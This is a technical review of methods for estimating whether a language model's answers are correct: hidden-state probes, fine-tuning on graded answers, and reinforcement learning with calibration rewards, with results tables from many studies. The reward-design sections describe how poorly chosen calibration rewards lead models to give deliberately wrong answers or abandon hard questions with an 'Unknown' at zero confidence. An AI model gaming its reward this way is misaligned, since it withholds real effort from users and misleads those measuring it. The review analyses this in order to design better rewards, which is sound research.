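| SQuAD | TriviaQA | 0.669 | 0.782 | 0.718 | 0.780 |
| TriviaQA | SQuAD | 0.733 | 0.789 | 0.787 | 0.826 |
| TriviaQA | Winogrande | 0.549 | 0.587 | 0.583 | 0.641 |
| RACE | MMLU | 0.663 | 0.681 | 0.735 | 0.757 |
| SWAG | MMLU | 0.547 | 0.522 | 0.640 | 0.682 |
| RACE | SWAG | 0.534 | 0.514 | 0.649 | 0.669 |

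The extra features raised AUROC in 32 of 36 comparisons across both models and formats. All four exceptions involved Llama 2 and SWAG. Accuracy, the study's main measure, rose in all 18 short-answer comparisons and 15 of the 18 multiple-choice ones.

The results also allow a rough comparison between adding a signal and adding a dataset. For each of the 12 combinations of model and test dataset, the baseline is the better of the two single training datasets. Adding the second training dataset changed AUROC by between −0.036 and +0.019. Adding the token-probability features instead changed it by between −0.005 and +0.113, and helped in 11 of the 12 cases. Two datasets are far fewer than Liu and colleagues' 41, but for a developer with only one or two, these features are the better addition, and collecting them takes almost no extra effort.

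Calibration usually got worse, with ECE rising in 30 of the 36 comparisons. For Llama 2, for example, it rose from 0.082 to 0.154 when the forest was trained on SQuAD and tested on TriviaQA. These differences matter more than the researchers allow when they treat them as negligible. They argue that ECE stayed below 0.2 and that recalibration could reduce it, but recalibration needs graded answers from the new domain. However, some of the low starting values came from forests that barely separated right answers from wrong ones, so the increase partly reflects more informative scores.

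The new features also introduced many errors, even where they helped overall. When the forest was trained on SWAG and tested on Llama 2's RACE answers, adding them corrected 473 judgements but made 443 others wrong.

To explain the failures, the researchers used SHAP, which divides each prediction into contributions from each feature. The five probability features contributed more than any hidden-state number for Mistral on MMLU, but not for Llama 2 on SWAG. The researchers think the forest gives the probability features too little weight in cases like the latter, as in the second worked combination.

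They tried to correct this by keeping only the 300 hidden-state numbers most correlated with correctness. They expected the probability features to help most with these 300, less with the full layer, and least with five layers together. This order appeared in seven of nine comparisons for each of three combinations of model and format, but in only three of nine for the fourth, Llama 2 on multiple choice.

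The SHAP results don't prove the explanation, because the researchers measured contributions on the forest's training dataset, not on the new one. Llama 2's option probabilities may be poor predictors of correctness on SWAG, in which case a low weight is appropriate. The tables also omit results for a forest trained only on the probability features, which could have done as well as the hybrid. The short-answer labels come from ROUGE-L, whose length bias may make some of the added features look more useful than they are.

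### Which features transfer to a new task

Srey and colleagues used linear probes to compare 19 feature sets on seven datasets and five models. The in-domain column below averages all five models, but the transfer columns cover only Qwen3-8B, so small differences between columns mean little.

| Features | In-domain | New dataset, same task | New task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states, averaged over tokens and layers | 0.828 | 0.797 | 0.640 |
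| Hidden state, last token and layer | 0.819 | 0.792 | 0.603 |
| Lookback ratio | 0.824 | 0.821 | 0.547 |
| Ten highest token probabilities | 0.753 | 0.639 | 0.588 |
| Internal variance | 0.756 | 0.760 | 0.746 |

The lookback ratio compares the attention each head gives to the prompt with the attention it gives to the answer generated so far. The ratio transferred best within a task but fell close to chance on a new task.

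Internal variance was the only feature set that clearly maintained its performance on new tasks. Its three numbers are two measures of how much the hidden state varies between layers and the entropy of the model's token probabilities. The researchers conclude that structured and compressed features are more robust in general. They name the highest token probabilities as another example, but in the table those probabilities did worse than averaged hidden states on new tasks. The ranking of the features also changed substantially with another model, Gemma 3 12B.

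Internal variance predicts correctness better when its three numbers are combined. On new tasks, they had AUROCs of 0.584, 0.661 and 0.421 alone and 0.746 together. In-domain, they had AUROCs of 0.515, 0.529 and 0.583 alone and 0.756 together. Independent errors can't explain the in-domain gain, because under the bell-curve assumptions above, three signals that weak would reach only about 0.59 together. One possible reason for the gain is that the numbers share variation unrelated to correctness, which a probe can subtract. Another is that a single number can rise with correctness on some datasets and fall with it on others. Srey and colleagues found such reversals for the two layer measures.

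Larger probes performed better in-domain when the features were weak, but they generally transferred worse. In one test, Srey and colleagues trained a linear probe and a small neural network on Qwen3-8B's last hidden state, using 128 factual claims from biographies. The network had an AUROC of 0.737 on similar biographies, slightly above the linear probe's 0.724. On eight other sets of claims, about subjects such as films, cities and inventions, the network averaged 0.572 and the linear probe 0.608.

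Extra labels from one source had a similar effect. Training the linear probe on 256 labelled biography claims instead of 64 raised its AUROC from 0.648 to 0.782 on similar biographies, but only from 0.581 to 0.620 on the eight other sets.

Srey and colleagues also used the eight sets to test their probes trained on all seven datasets pooled. These are average AUROCs:

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
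|---|---|---|---|
| Last hidden state, pooled training | 0.577 | 0.587 | 0.551 |
| Internal variance, pooled training | 0.681 | 0.591 | 0.660 |
| Average of three probes, pooled training | 0.673 | 0.615 | 0.660 |
| Token entropy, no training | 0.682 | 0.606 | 0.662 |
| Semantic entropy, five samples, no training | 0.668 | 0.626 | 0.634 |

The third row shows the average prediction of three probes, which use the lookback ratio, internal variance, and the highest token probabilities in every layer, respectively. For Gemma, the lookback probe alone scored 0.486, yet the average beat all three probes. For Qwen, the average scored 0.014 below the best probe. Plain averaging is a sensible default because a developer can't know in advance which probe will fail, and averaging has no learned weights that could favor the wrong signal.

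Token entropy did about as well as the trained probes, and it needs no graded answers. Drawing five samples didn't consistently beat it either. Any combination should therefore outperform token entropy before a developer pays for labels or repeated sampling.

### Written reasoning and hidden states

In *When Words Fall Short*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared hidden features with stated confidence and then tried to combine their strengths. Their estimator is a full copy of the language model with an extra output layer that reads the hidden state at the end of a response. Stated confidence came from models trained with reinforcement learning to report it accurately.

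For Qwen3-8B trained on HotpotQA, the estimator had an AUROC of 0.757 on new HotpotQA questions, compared with 0.596 for stated confidence. Several earlier papers had found that stated confidence did better, and Xu and colleagues think overfitted estimators are part of the reason. As they trained an estimator for longer, its Brier score kept improving on the training data but worsened from 0.184 to 0.258 on other datasets.

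Their combined method, IPoET (Iterative Policy-Estimator Training), doesn't ask the model for a confidence level. The model writes its reasoning and an answer, and the estimator reads both. Training alternates between two steps. The researchers first freeze the estimator and train the model with the reward

z − (s − z)²,

plus a term for the correct format. Here z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, and s is the estimator's score. A correct answer earns 0.99 if the estimator scores it 0.9, but 0.84 if it scores it 0.6. The model therefore benefits from writing reasoning that makes its correctness easier to judge. The researchers then freeze the model, collect and grade new answers, and update the estimator.

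The table gives average AUROCs on datasets outside the training domain.

| Trained on | Model | Stated confidence | Estimator alone | IPoET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Qwen3-8B | 0.646 | 0.724 | 0.738 |
| HotpotQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.674 | 0.746 | 0.737 |
| Big-Math | Qwen3-8B | 0.600 | 0.684 | 0.698 |
| Big-Math | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.616 | 0.616 | 0.622 |

On new domains, IPoET improved on the estimator alone by at most 0.014 and did worse in one case, while its in-domain gains reached 0.043. The alternation therefore added little on new domains, and most of the advantage over stated confidence came from using hidden states with controlled training. In the last row, stated confidence also had the best Brier score (0.219, against 0.226 for IPoET and 0.235 for the estimator).

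Xu and colleagues also ran the estimator on Qwen responses that included the model's stated confidence and its reasons for it. Outside the training domain, AUROC was 0.719 after HotpotQA training and 0.662 after Big-Math training, both slightly below the estimator's results on ordinary responses. Xu and colleagues suggest that the self-assessment diluted useful information in the reasoning. But a differently trained model wrote those responses. The estimator also didn't receive the stated number as a separate input, so adding that number might still improve a logistic regression.

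None of these experiments measures how much each of the three signals contributes on an unseen domain. Neither the July 2025 hybrid nor Srey and colleagues' feature sets include repeated samples or stated confidence, and Xu and colleagues deliberately avoided repeated sampling. A direct test would be to fit the three-input regression on several domains, remove each signal in turn, and measure how much performance drops on domains left out of training. Ghosh and colleagues' 842 questions would be a good start, once the probes are retrained to predict correctness.

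### What each signal costs

A linear probe adds almost no computation, since the model produces the hidden states anyway, but it needs graded answers and access to the model's internals. Stating confidence usually takes only a few extra words, though reasoning about it takes longer. On 1,000 HotpotQA questions, Xu and colleagues' system took 500 seconds, compared with 555 for the model that wrote out its reasoning about confidence. The estimator processes a response in one pass but requires a second 8-billion-parameter model in memory.

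Repeated sampling takes the most compute, since ten extra samples mean generating 11 answers instead of one. A developer could sample only when the probe and stated confidence are uncertain or disagree. If that happens for 20% of questions, the average falls to three answers per question. Sampling selectively is riskier in a new domain, where the probe may be confidently wrong and never trigger the extra samples.

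Developers without access to a model's internals can run its text through an open model and probe that model instead. Srey and colleagues did this with long texts written by Qwen3-8B. Internal variance from the smaller Qwen3-4B had an average AUROC of 0.687, about the same as the 0.681 from Qwen3-8B itself. Using Gemma 3 12B lowered the average to 0.643. *Trust in One Round* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) takes the same approach with BERT, a much smaller text encoder, and measures how smoothly its hidden states change from token to token.

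### When every signal is wrong

Suppose a model has learned from its training text that people use only 10% of their brains. All ten samples repeat the claim, the model states a confidence of 0.95, and the probe gives 0.90. The first combination in the worked example would output 0.93.

Better weights can't correct an error that all three signals share. If a wrong answer scores higher than a right one on every signal, any combination with positive weights will also rank the wrong answer higher. The signals share such errors because they come from the same model. Stated confidence and agreement among samples both did badly on TruthfulQA in Tian and colleagues' tests, and Lu's probes tended to repeat the model's own misjudgements.

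The probe is the signal most likely to differ from the other two, because training on graded answers can help it detect particular misconceptions. Cho and colleagues' probe did far better than P(True) on TruthfulQA after training on that dataset, though it may have learned how the dataset words its false answers. For a misconception that the training data doesn't cover, the predictor needs evidence from outside the model, such as a search result that contradicts the answer.

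## Fine-tuning language models on graded answers from several domains

Stated confidence was the weakest of the three signals that Ghosh and colleagues compared, but they took it from off-the-shelf models. Fine-tuning a model on its own graded answers can make its stated confidence more accurate. In 2022, Anthropic fine-tuned models to predict P(IK), the probability that they know the answer to a question. Later studies have mostly trained models to judge or rate an answer.

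### From graded answers to a confidence target

The procedure has four steps:

1. The model answers a few thousand questions, once or several times each.
2. A program, a person or another model grades the answers.
3. The researchers turn the grades into a target, the confidence that the model should have given.
4. They fine-tune the model to output that target when it sees the question and answer.

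The third step leaves the most room for choice. Suppose a model correctly answers 784 when asked for 831 − 47. It gets 40% of such subtractions right, and seven of ten repeated samples also give 784. Across the dataset, when seven of ten samples agree on an answer, that answer is right 55% of the time. These invented figures give four possible targets for the same answer:

| Target | Value |
|---|---|
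| Yes/no label | 1 |
| Accuracy on similar questions | 0.40 |
| Share of repeated samples that are correct | 0.70 |
| Accuracy of answers with the same sampling consistency | 0.55 |

A yes/no label is the easiest target to obtain, and as in the 2022 experiment, the model can still learn a probability from conflicting labels on similar answers. Accuracy on similar questions is less noisy but assigns the same target to right and wrong answers. The other two targets vary by question but require repeated sampling.

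Training can also change the model's answers. One way to prevent this is to have the original model answer and use the fine-tuned copy only to judge those answers. Another is to train one model to write its usual answer followed by a confidence level. This takes less compute to run, but the answers may still change.

### Arithmetic with GPT-3

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, fine-tuned GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, to state its confidence in arithmetic answers. They divided 21 kinds of problem into sub-tasks by number of digits and format. The target confidence for each answer was GPT-3's accuracy on 100 questions from the same sub-task, so even 10 × 10 = 100 could get a low one if the model usually failed at two-digit multiplication. They kept GPT-3's original answers throughout and changed only the confidence.

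The training set covered addition and subtraction. One test set covered multiplication and division, and the other, "Multi-answer", had questions with many right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208. GPT-3's median accuracy across sub-tasks was 21% on the training set and 65% on Multi-answer, so a calibrated model had to express much higher confidence on Multi-answer.

| Method | Multi-answer: Brier | Multi-answer: ECE | Multiply-divide: Brier | Multiply-divide: ECE |
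|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number, trained on sub-task accuracy | 0.220 | 0.164 | 0.155 | 0.190 |
| Probability of "True", trained on yes/no labels | 0.337 | 0.384 | 0.117 | 0.071 |
| Probability of the answer itself, untrained | 0.374 | 0.337 | 0.104 | 0.094 |
| Constant chosen on the training set | 0.341 | 0.311 | 0.153 | 0.085 |

The stated numbers did best on Multi-answer, although they were still too low. On multiplication and division, they did no better than the constant baseline, and the probability the model assigned to its answer without fine-tuning had the best Brier score. That probability predicts correctness poorly on Multi-answer because the model divides probability among many correct answers.

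The range of training targets also mattered. When Lin and colleagues trained on multiplication and division instead, few targets were above 50%, and the Brier score on Multi-answer worsened from 0.220 to 0.363. They suspect the model could state only numbers that had appeared as targets.

More training didn't always help. If a model gets one of two questions in a sub-task right, the target for both is 0.5. A model that assigns 1 to the right answer and 0 to the wrong one incurs a loss on both, so further training pushes it towards 0.5. The researchers therefore stopped after about 2,700 of their 10,000 examples. Putting fifty examples in the prompt worked nearly as well as fine-tuning.

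They also tested whether simple cues could explain the results by fitting a regression on the operator, number of digits and number format. On Multi-answer, the regression had a Brier score of 0.297, close to the 0.290 of a GPT-3 model trained to state its confidence in words. The gap was larger on multiplication and division, where the regression scored 0.177 and GPT-3 scored 0.127. All the questions were arithmetic, so the experiment is only a narrow test of transfer.

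### Sixteen datasets and low-rank fine-tuning

Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, sampled about 20,000 questions from a much broader mixture of 16 datasets, covering subjects including science exams, commonsense reasoning, reading comprehension and mathematics. The targets were yes/no labels. They tested six models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families on MMLU, both in its usual multiple-choice form and with the options removed.

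They compared three predictors:

- a small neural network that reads the last layer of the frozen language model;
- the same network, with low-rank adapters (LoRA) that let training adjust the language model too;
- LoRA with a prompt asking whether the answer is correct, which reads the confidence from the model's "yes" and "no" options.

LoRA keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and adds a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and the rank of 8 used here, B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, so training adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

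Kapoor and colleagues' probe, a small neural network trained on the frozen model, beat the untrained methods on multiple choice. But open-ended questions required changing the model itself, and LoRA with the prompt did best. This agrees with Liu and colleagues' finding that full fine-tuning beat probes on new tasks. The comparison may be unfair to probes because Kapoor and colleagues read only the last layer, and Srey and colleagues found that small neural networks often transfer worse than linear probes.

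Fine-tuning needs regularization to keep the model calibrated, so the researchers penalized changes to its original word predictions on the answer text. Average ECE was 0.108 with the penalty and 0.299 without it, while AUROC hardly changed (0.716 with, 0.702 without).

Training on about 1,000 graded examples was almost as useful as training on 20,000 for open-ended MMLU, and the gains shrank after about 5,000. If the smaller sets kept the same mixture, 1,000 examples would be about 60 per dataset. The researchers didn't vary the number of datasets, so their results show the value of adding examples to training data that is already varied.

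The training mixture contained almost no social science, but the predictors did about as well on MMLU's social science subjects as on the rest. This is a mild test of transfer, since the mixture included other exam questions. LoRA with the prompt, when trained on multiple-choice questions and tested on open-ended answers, beat even a frozen-model predictor trained on open-ended answers. It also gave lower confidence on unanswerable questions than the untrained methods did.

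Programming was further from the training data. On 62 easy coding problems, Mistral 7B's AUROC rose from 0.662 for the untrained method to 0.851, and its ECE fell from 0.702 to 0.214. The instruction-tuned Mistral's AUROC also rose, from 0.471 to 0.702, but its ECE worsened slightly, from 0.527 to 0.561. Llama 2 7B solved only two of the problems, too few for its AUROC to be very informative.

To see how much of the signal came from the question alone, the team replaced the model's answers in the training data with wrong ones but kept the original correctness labels. The resulting predictor did about as well as the frozen network and clearly worse than one trained on the real answers, so recognizing hard questions explains a good part of the performance but not all of it.

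### Three domains, separately and together

The most useful recent comparison is *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, in which Steyvers, Belem and Smyth fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. They trained a separate version on each of MMLU-Pro, GSM8K and TriviaQA, and another on all three.

For each question, they drew ten samples and took the most common answer. They then looked up how often answers with that level of agreement were correct in the same dataset. In MMLU-Pro, for example, eight matching samples out of ten might correspond to an accuracy of 0.35, so the target would be 0.35 plus a little random noise. The model learned to write the most common answer and this target.

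The table shows GPT-4.1-mini's results on new questions from the three training datasets. The fourth column covers the two versions that were each trained on only one of the other datasets.

| Test questions | Measure | Before training | Trained on a different dataset | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | AUROC | 0.52 | 0.55, 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
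| GSM8K | AUROC | 0.53 | 0.61, 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| TriviaQA | AUROC | 0.75 | 0.71, 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| MMLU-Pro | ECE | 0.61 | 0.08, 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| GSM8K | ECE | 0.75 | 0.16, 0.38 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| TriviaQA | ECE | 0.41 | 0.04, 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

A model trained on all three datasets did about as well on each as a model trained on that dataset alone. A single answer from the combined model was also nearly as informative as ten samples. Sampling consistency had AUROCs of 0.71, 0.80 and 0.79 on the three test sets.

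The untrained model's high ECE is partly due to the test design. The researchers evened out sampling consistency in the test sets too, which left harder questions. GPT-4.1-mini also had to answer GSM8K with only a number, presumably without written working, and got only 21% of the selected problems right. Its confidence before training clustered around 0.85 to 0.95, so almost any training that lowered its confidence would have improved ECE.

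Training on one dataset could also reduce accuracy on another. Training GPT-4.1-mini on TriviaQA alone lowered its GSM8K accuracy from 21% to 6%. The model trained on the combined data scored 20%, so including some mathematics prevented most of the drop, even though combined training gave little improvement in AUROC over training on GSM8K alone.

The tests on unfamiliar benchmarks used only model versions trained on all three datasets. MetaMedQA asks about medical cases and includes "I don't know" among its options, and the LegalBench questions cover legal reasoning. Each cell shows the values before and after training.

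| New benchmark | GPT-4.1-mini AUROC | GPT-4.1-mini ECE | Llama AUROC | Llama ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.67 → 0.73 | 0.10 → 0.18 | 0.66 → 0.67 | 0.08 → 0.18 |
| MetaMedQA | 0.71 → 0.75 | 0.23 → 0.18 | 0.54 → 0.71 | 0.27 → 0.09 |
| LegalBench | 0.58 → 0.63 | 0.33 → 0.20 | 0.60 → 0.64 | 0.34 → 0.08 |

Ranking improved everywhere, though often only slightly. Calibration improved in medicine and law but worsened on TruthfulQA for both models. The models had answered about 80% of the TruthfulQA questions correctly and were already fairly well calibrated there. Training on datasets where they were right much less often probably made them underconfident, as GPT-3 was on Multi-answer.

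Steyvers and colleagues conclude that transfer works better when training spans several domains, but their results for confidence ratings offer little support for this. Training GPT-4.1-mini on one dataset raised its AUROC on another by an average of 0.05, and training it on the combined datasets also raised its AUROC by 0.05 on new benchmarks (TruthfulQA, MetaMedQA and LegalBench). For Llama, the gains were 0.04 and 0.07. The single-dataset and combined gains come from different test questions, because the researchers never tested the single-dataset versions on the new benchmarks.

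### Rating one answer and comparing two questions

Steyvers and colleagues also trained the models to compare two questions and pick the one they were more likely to answer correctly, without giving a numerical confidence. The training target was the question with the higher sampling consistency.

If the model used the same internal estimate for both kinds of report, training on one should help with the other. The table gives GPT-4.1-mini's averages over the three new benchmarks after training on the combined datasets. The last column shows the share of pairs in which the model chose the question with more consistent samples.

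| Trained to | Rating: AUROC | Rating: ECE | Comparing: agreement with consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.60 |
| Rate one answer | 0.70 | 0.19 | 0.58 |
| Compare two questions | 0.63 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| Do both | 0.74 | 0.14 | 0.73 |

Training a model on either rating or comparing did not improve the other skill. Learning to compare did not improve even the ranking of the model's ratings, which is more surprising than its failure to teach the model which numbers to state. The researchers infer that the model learns rating and comparing separately. Another possibility is that both rely on the same estimate, but fine-tuning mostly teaches the model to express it in one format.

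Training on both ratings and comparisons gave GPT-4.1-mini the best results in every column. Llama's ratings improved too, but its comparisons were slightly worse than after training on comparisons alone (0.66 against 0.69). Joint training also used more examples, apparently 4,800 ratings and 6,000 comparisons, so the variety of tasks may not account for the whole gain.

The evidence for combining domains is stronger for comparisons than for ratings. Training on one dataset raised agreement with consistency on another by less than 0.01 on average for either model. Training on the combined set raised it on the new benchmarks by 0.07 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.13 for Llama. But the tests again differed, and the combined set had three times as many pairs.

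### A training set with almost no low confidence

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) applies a similar method to Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. Cacioli preregistered the plan and stopping criteria. The model answered 2,000 TriviaQA questions ten times each, and the target confidence for each question depended on how many of the ten answers were correct, from 5% for none to 95% for all.

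Under the plan, training used only questions whose most common answer was correct, to avoid training the model on wrong answers. This removed 893 questions, including nearly all those with low targets. Most of the remaining 1,107 had a target of 95%, so the model could do well in training by outputting 95% every time. AUROC on new trivia questions fell from 0.554 to 0.509, accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%, and the study failed under its preregistered rules.

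In an exploratory test, Cacioli then repeated the training with all 2,000 questions, and AUROC rose to 0.774. A control trained on the same answers with shuffled confidence targets scored 0.501, so the gain depended on matching each target to the right question.

Even so, the model learned little more than a yes/no judgement. It assigned 5% confidence to 494 of the 1,000 test answers and 95% to 498. The first group was correct 22.3% of the time and the second 77.1%, which implies an ECE of about 0.18. In the training data, 85% of the questions had either zero or ten correct samples, so the targets included few examples of moderate confidence. A probe on the original model's middle layer had an AUROC of 0.837 and avoided the 7.5-point loss in accuracy that came with fine-tuning.

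The paper also reports an AUROC of 0.999 for ten-sample consistency and says the fine-tuned model recovers about three-quarters of it. That comparison is misleading if the consistency score counts correct samples, as the method suggests, because computing the score would then require the reference answer, which a user wouldn't have.

On MMLU, AUROC rose from 0.535 to 0.616 after training on trivia alone. Accuracy also rose, from 54.2% to 77.4%, but the answer format changed and each version of the model needed its own parser. Both gains come from a single run of one small model, so the evidence for them is weak.

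The filter's aim was sensible, but *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) recommends a better way to achieve it, which is to train the reasoning and answer only on correct responses and the confidence on all responses. Restricting the confidence training to correct responses narrowed the range of confidence and weakened calibration. Training only the confidence left accuracy far below that of the other versions.

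### Domains, examples or a better scale

Most of the improvement in calibration seems to come from learning a better scale for confidence scores. GPT-4.1-mini could have cut its ECE on GSM8K from 0.75 to about zero, without ranking answers any better, by always stating a confidence of 0.21, its accuracy on that dataset.

Steyvers and colleagues tested the effect of the targets' scale by training GPT-4.1-mini to state its raw sampling consistency instead of the matching accuracy. AUROC was about the same with either target, but ECE on the training domains was 0.27 higher with raw consistency. The random noise in the targets changed neither measure much but increased the number of distinct confidence values on TriviaQA from 12 to 81.

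A scale learned on one dataset may be wrong for another. When eight out of ten samples match, accuracy can be 35% on MMLU-Pro but quite different in law. This may be why calibration improved greatly on the training domains but unevenly on new ones.

Adding examples helps less after about the first 1,000, at least in Kapoor and colleagues' mixture. But the examples need to cover low, medium and high confidence. Cacioli's filtered set had more than 1,000 questions but taught the model nothing useful about its confidence.

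The benefit of adding domains is the least certain. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found no stable gains from confidence predictors trained on hidden states from one domain and tested on another, across factual recall, logic and mathematics. But *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) reports that a separate confidence model trained only on mathematics stayed well calibrated on factual questions. That model learned from answers produced at several stages of the language model's training, which may have supplied a different kind of variety.

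An inexpensive next step would be to test Steyvers and colleagues' single-dataset versions on the same medical, legal and truthfulness questions as the combined version. The combined training set was apparently two to six times larger than each single set, so every version should be trained on the same number of examples, such as 800, the size of the TriviaQA set.

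## Reinforcement learning with rewards for calibration

Reinforcement learning (RL) requires only a score for each response, whereas fine-tuning on graded answers requires a target confidence for every answer. In RL, the model answers a question and states its confidence, a program grades the answer, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The model can learn accurate confidence if the scoring formula gives honest confidence reports the highest reward.

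### Why correctness alone gives no reason to report doubt

Most reasoning models learn from RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. "I don't know" also earns 0, so even a guess with a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected reward. If the prompt asks for a confidence level, that number doesn't affect the reward, so training does nothing to keep it accurate.

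In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two different paragraphs. The trained model got 63.0% of the questions right, with an ECE of 0.37, a Brier score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. A model with the same accuracy that always claimed 100% confidence would get the same ECE, Brier score and AUROC.

### The RLCR reward

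Their alternative, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), uses the reward

R = z − (q − z)²,

where q is the stated confidence and z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. The squared term is the Brier score of a single answer. (Xu and colleagues' IPoET applies the same formula to an estimator's score instead of a stated number.)

A correct answer earns 1 − (1 − q)², and an incorrect one earns −q². If the answer has a probability p of being correct, the expected reward is

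p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

The last term is zero only when q equals p, so the best confidence to report is the true chance of success. For an answer with a 70% chance of being correct, the expected reward is 0.49 at a confidence of 0.7, 0.45 at 0.5 and 0.40 at 1.0.

When the model states its confidence honestly, the expected reward is p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. But this incentive is weak on hard questions. Raising the chance of success from 0% to 10% adds only 0.01 to the expected reward, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. Under RLVR, either improvement adds 0.10.

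### Rewards that make wrong answers attractive

The model chooses both its answer and its confidence, so a bad reward can encourage deliberately wrong answers. If the reward were only the Brier penalty, a model could write nonsense, state a confidence of 0 and receive a perfect score. The table gives the expected reward for honest confidence under five formulas.

| Reward | Deliberately wrong | 30% chance | 50% chance | 70% chance | 90% chance |
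|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Brier penalty only | 0 | −0.21 | −0.25 | −0.21 | −0.09 |
| RLCR | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| RLCR with a doubled Brier penalty | 0 | −0.12 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| Correctness minus log loss | 0 | −0.31 | −0.19 | 0.09 | 0.57 |

Log loss has no upper limit, so however large the bonus for correctness, a model can earn more on sufficiently hard questions by giving a deliberately wrong answer than by trying to answer correctly. The Brier penalty never exceeds 1, so a bonus of 1 is enough to prevent this. Even a bounded penalty needs a suitable weight, as the row with the doubled penalty shows.

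Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, give a simple condition for rewards under which a model does best by reporting its confidence honestly. The model has no incentive to answer wrongly if, at zero confidence, a correct answer earns at least as much as a wrong one. RLCR only just meets this condition, because both earn 0.

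They trained Qwen2.5-3B Instruct with each reward, using several datasets separately. These are some of its in-domain accuracies:

| Reward | Big-Math, hard | DeepMath, easy | Modified HotpotQA, easy | Modified HotpotQA, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32.3% | 53.1% | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 31.2% | 51.1% | 63.2% | 20.3% |
| RLCR with a doubled Brier penalty | 31.9% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 9.6% |
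| Correctness minus log loss | 27.5% | 0.0% | 20.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier penalty only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On the modified HotpotQA, doubling the penalty reduced the model's correct answers by about a sixth on easy questions and by over half on hard ones. The model seems to have stopped attempting the questions it was least likely to get right, and some responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. On ordinary HotpotQA, the same reward left accuracy almost unchanged (65.1%, against 65.7% with a reward for correctness only), so a test on one dataset can miss the problem.

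Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee good accuracy either. A model trained with another reward that meets it, a hybrid of Brier and log loss, reached only 33.1% accuracy on easy DeepMath questions. When the chance of success is low, this reward's expected value is about half of RLCR's, which may have given the model too little incentive to answer correctly.

### RLCR in its own domain and in new ones

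Damani and colleagues trained separate RLCR models on two datasets. The first had 20,000 HotpotQA questions, and they removed zero, one or both of the relevant paragraphs from each, so the evidence was often incomplete. The second had 15,000 math problems from Big-Math. They used GRPO, an RL algorithm that samples several responses to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

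The HotpotQA model was tested on six new datasets: TriviaQA, SimpleQA (obscure facts), MATH-500, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and GPQA. The mathematics model's five new datasets were HotpotQA and the four of these that don't involve mathematics. The tests therefore covered new tasks as well as new datasets.

Their strongest comparison used a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned to judge the RLVR model's answers. They tried two training losses for this classifier, and the table reports the one with the lower Brier score on new datasets. Each cell gives the in-domain result, then the average on new datasets.

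| Trained on | Method | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | No training | 39.7%, 53.3% | 0.54, 0.54 | 0.53, 0.41 | 0.53, 0.40 |
| HotpotQA | RLVR | 63.0%, 53.9% | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.37, 0.46 | 0.37, 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | RLVR and classifier | 63.0%, 53.9% | 0.66, 0.58 | 0.22, 0.27 | 0.07, 0.24 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1%, 56.2% | 0.69, 0.68 | 0.21, 0.21 | 0.03, 0.21 |
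| Big-Math | No training | 56.1%, 47.8% | 0.56, 0.53 | 0.40, 0.46 | 0.39, 0.45 |
| Big-Math | RLVR and classifier | 72.9%, 52.5% | 0.78, 0.57 | 0.15, 0.28 | 0.10, 0.27 |
| Big-Math | RLCR | 72.7%, 50.9% | 0.67, 0.60 | 0.17, 0.28 | 0.10, 0.25 |
| Big-Math | Fine-tuning, then RLCR | 72.2%, 43.8% | 0.78, 0.66 | 0.14, 0.24 | 0.08, 0.18 |

After training on HotpotQA, RLCR kept nearly all its ranking ability on new datasets, while the classifier lost much of its own. RLCR's calibration transferred less well. Its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.21, and it still tended to be overconfident on the new datasets. When it gave several different answers to one question, its confidence in them often added up to more than 1.

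RLCR's results are weaker in mathematics. The classifier ranked in-domain answers much better than RLCR did, and RLCR's advantage on new datasets was small. Its Brier score on those datasets was 0.28, worse than the 0.25 from always stating 50% confidence. Fine-tuning the model on 500 examples of uncertainty analysis before reinforcement learning improved its confidence estimates but cut its accuracy on new datasets below that of the untrained model.

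The calibration reward mattered more than the written analysis of uncertainty that RLCR models produce before stating a confidence. Without the analysis, the HotpotQA model's ECE on new datasets rose only from 0.21 to 0.26. Asking the RLVR model for the same analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.46 to 0.39.

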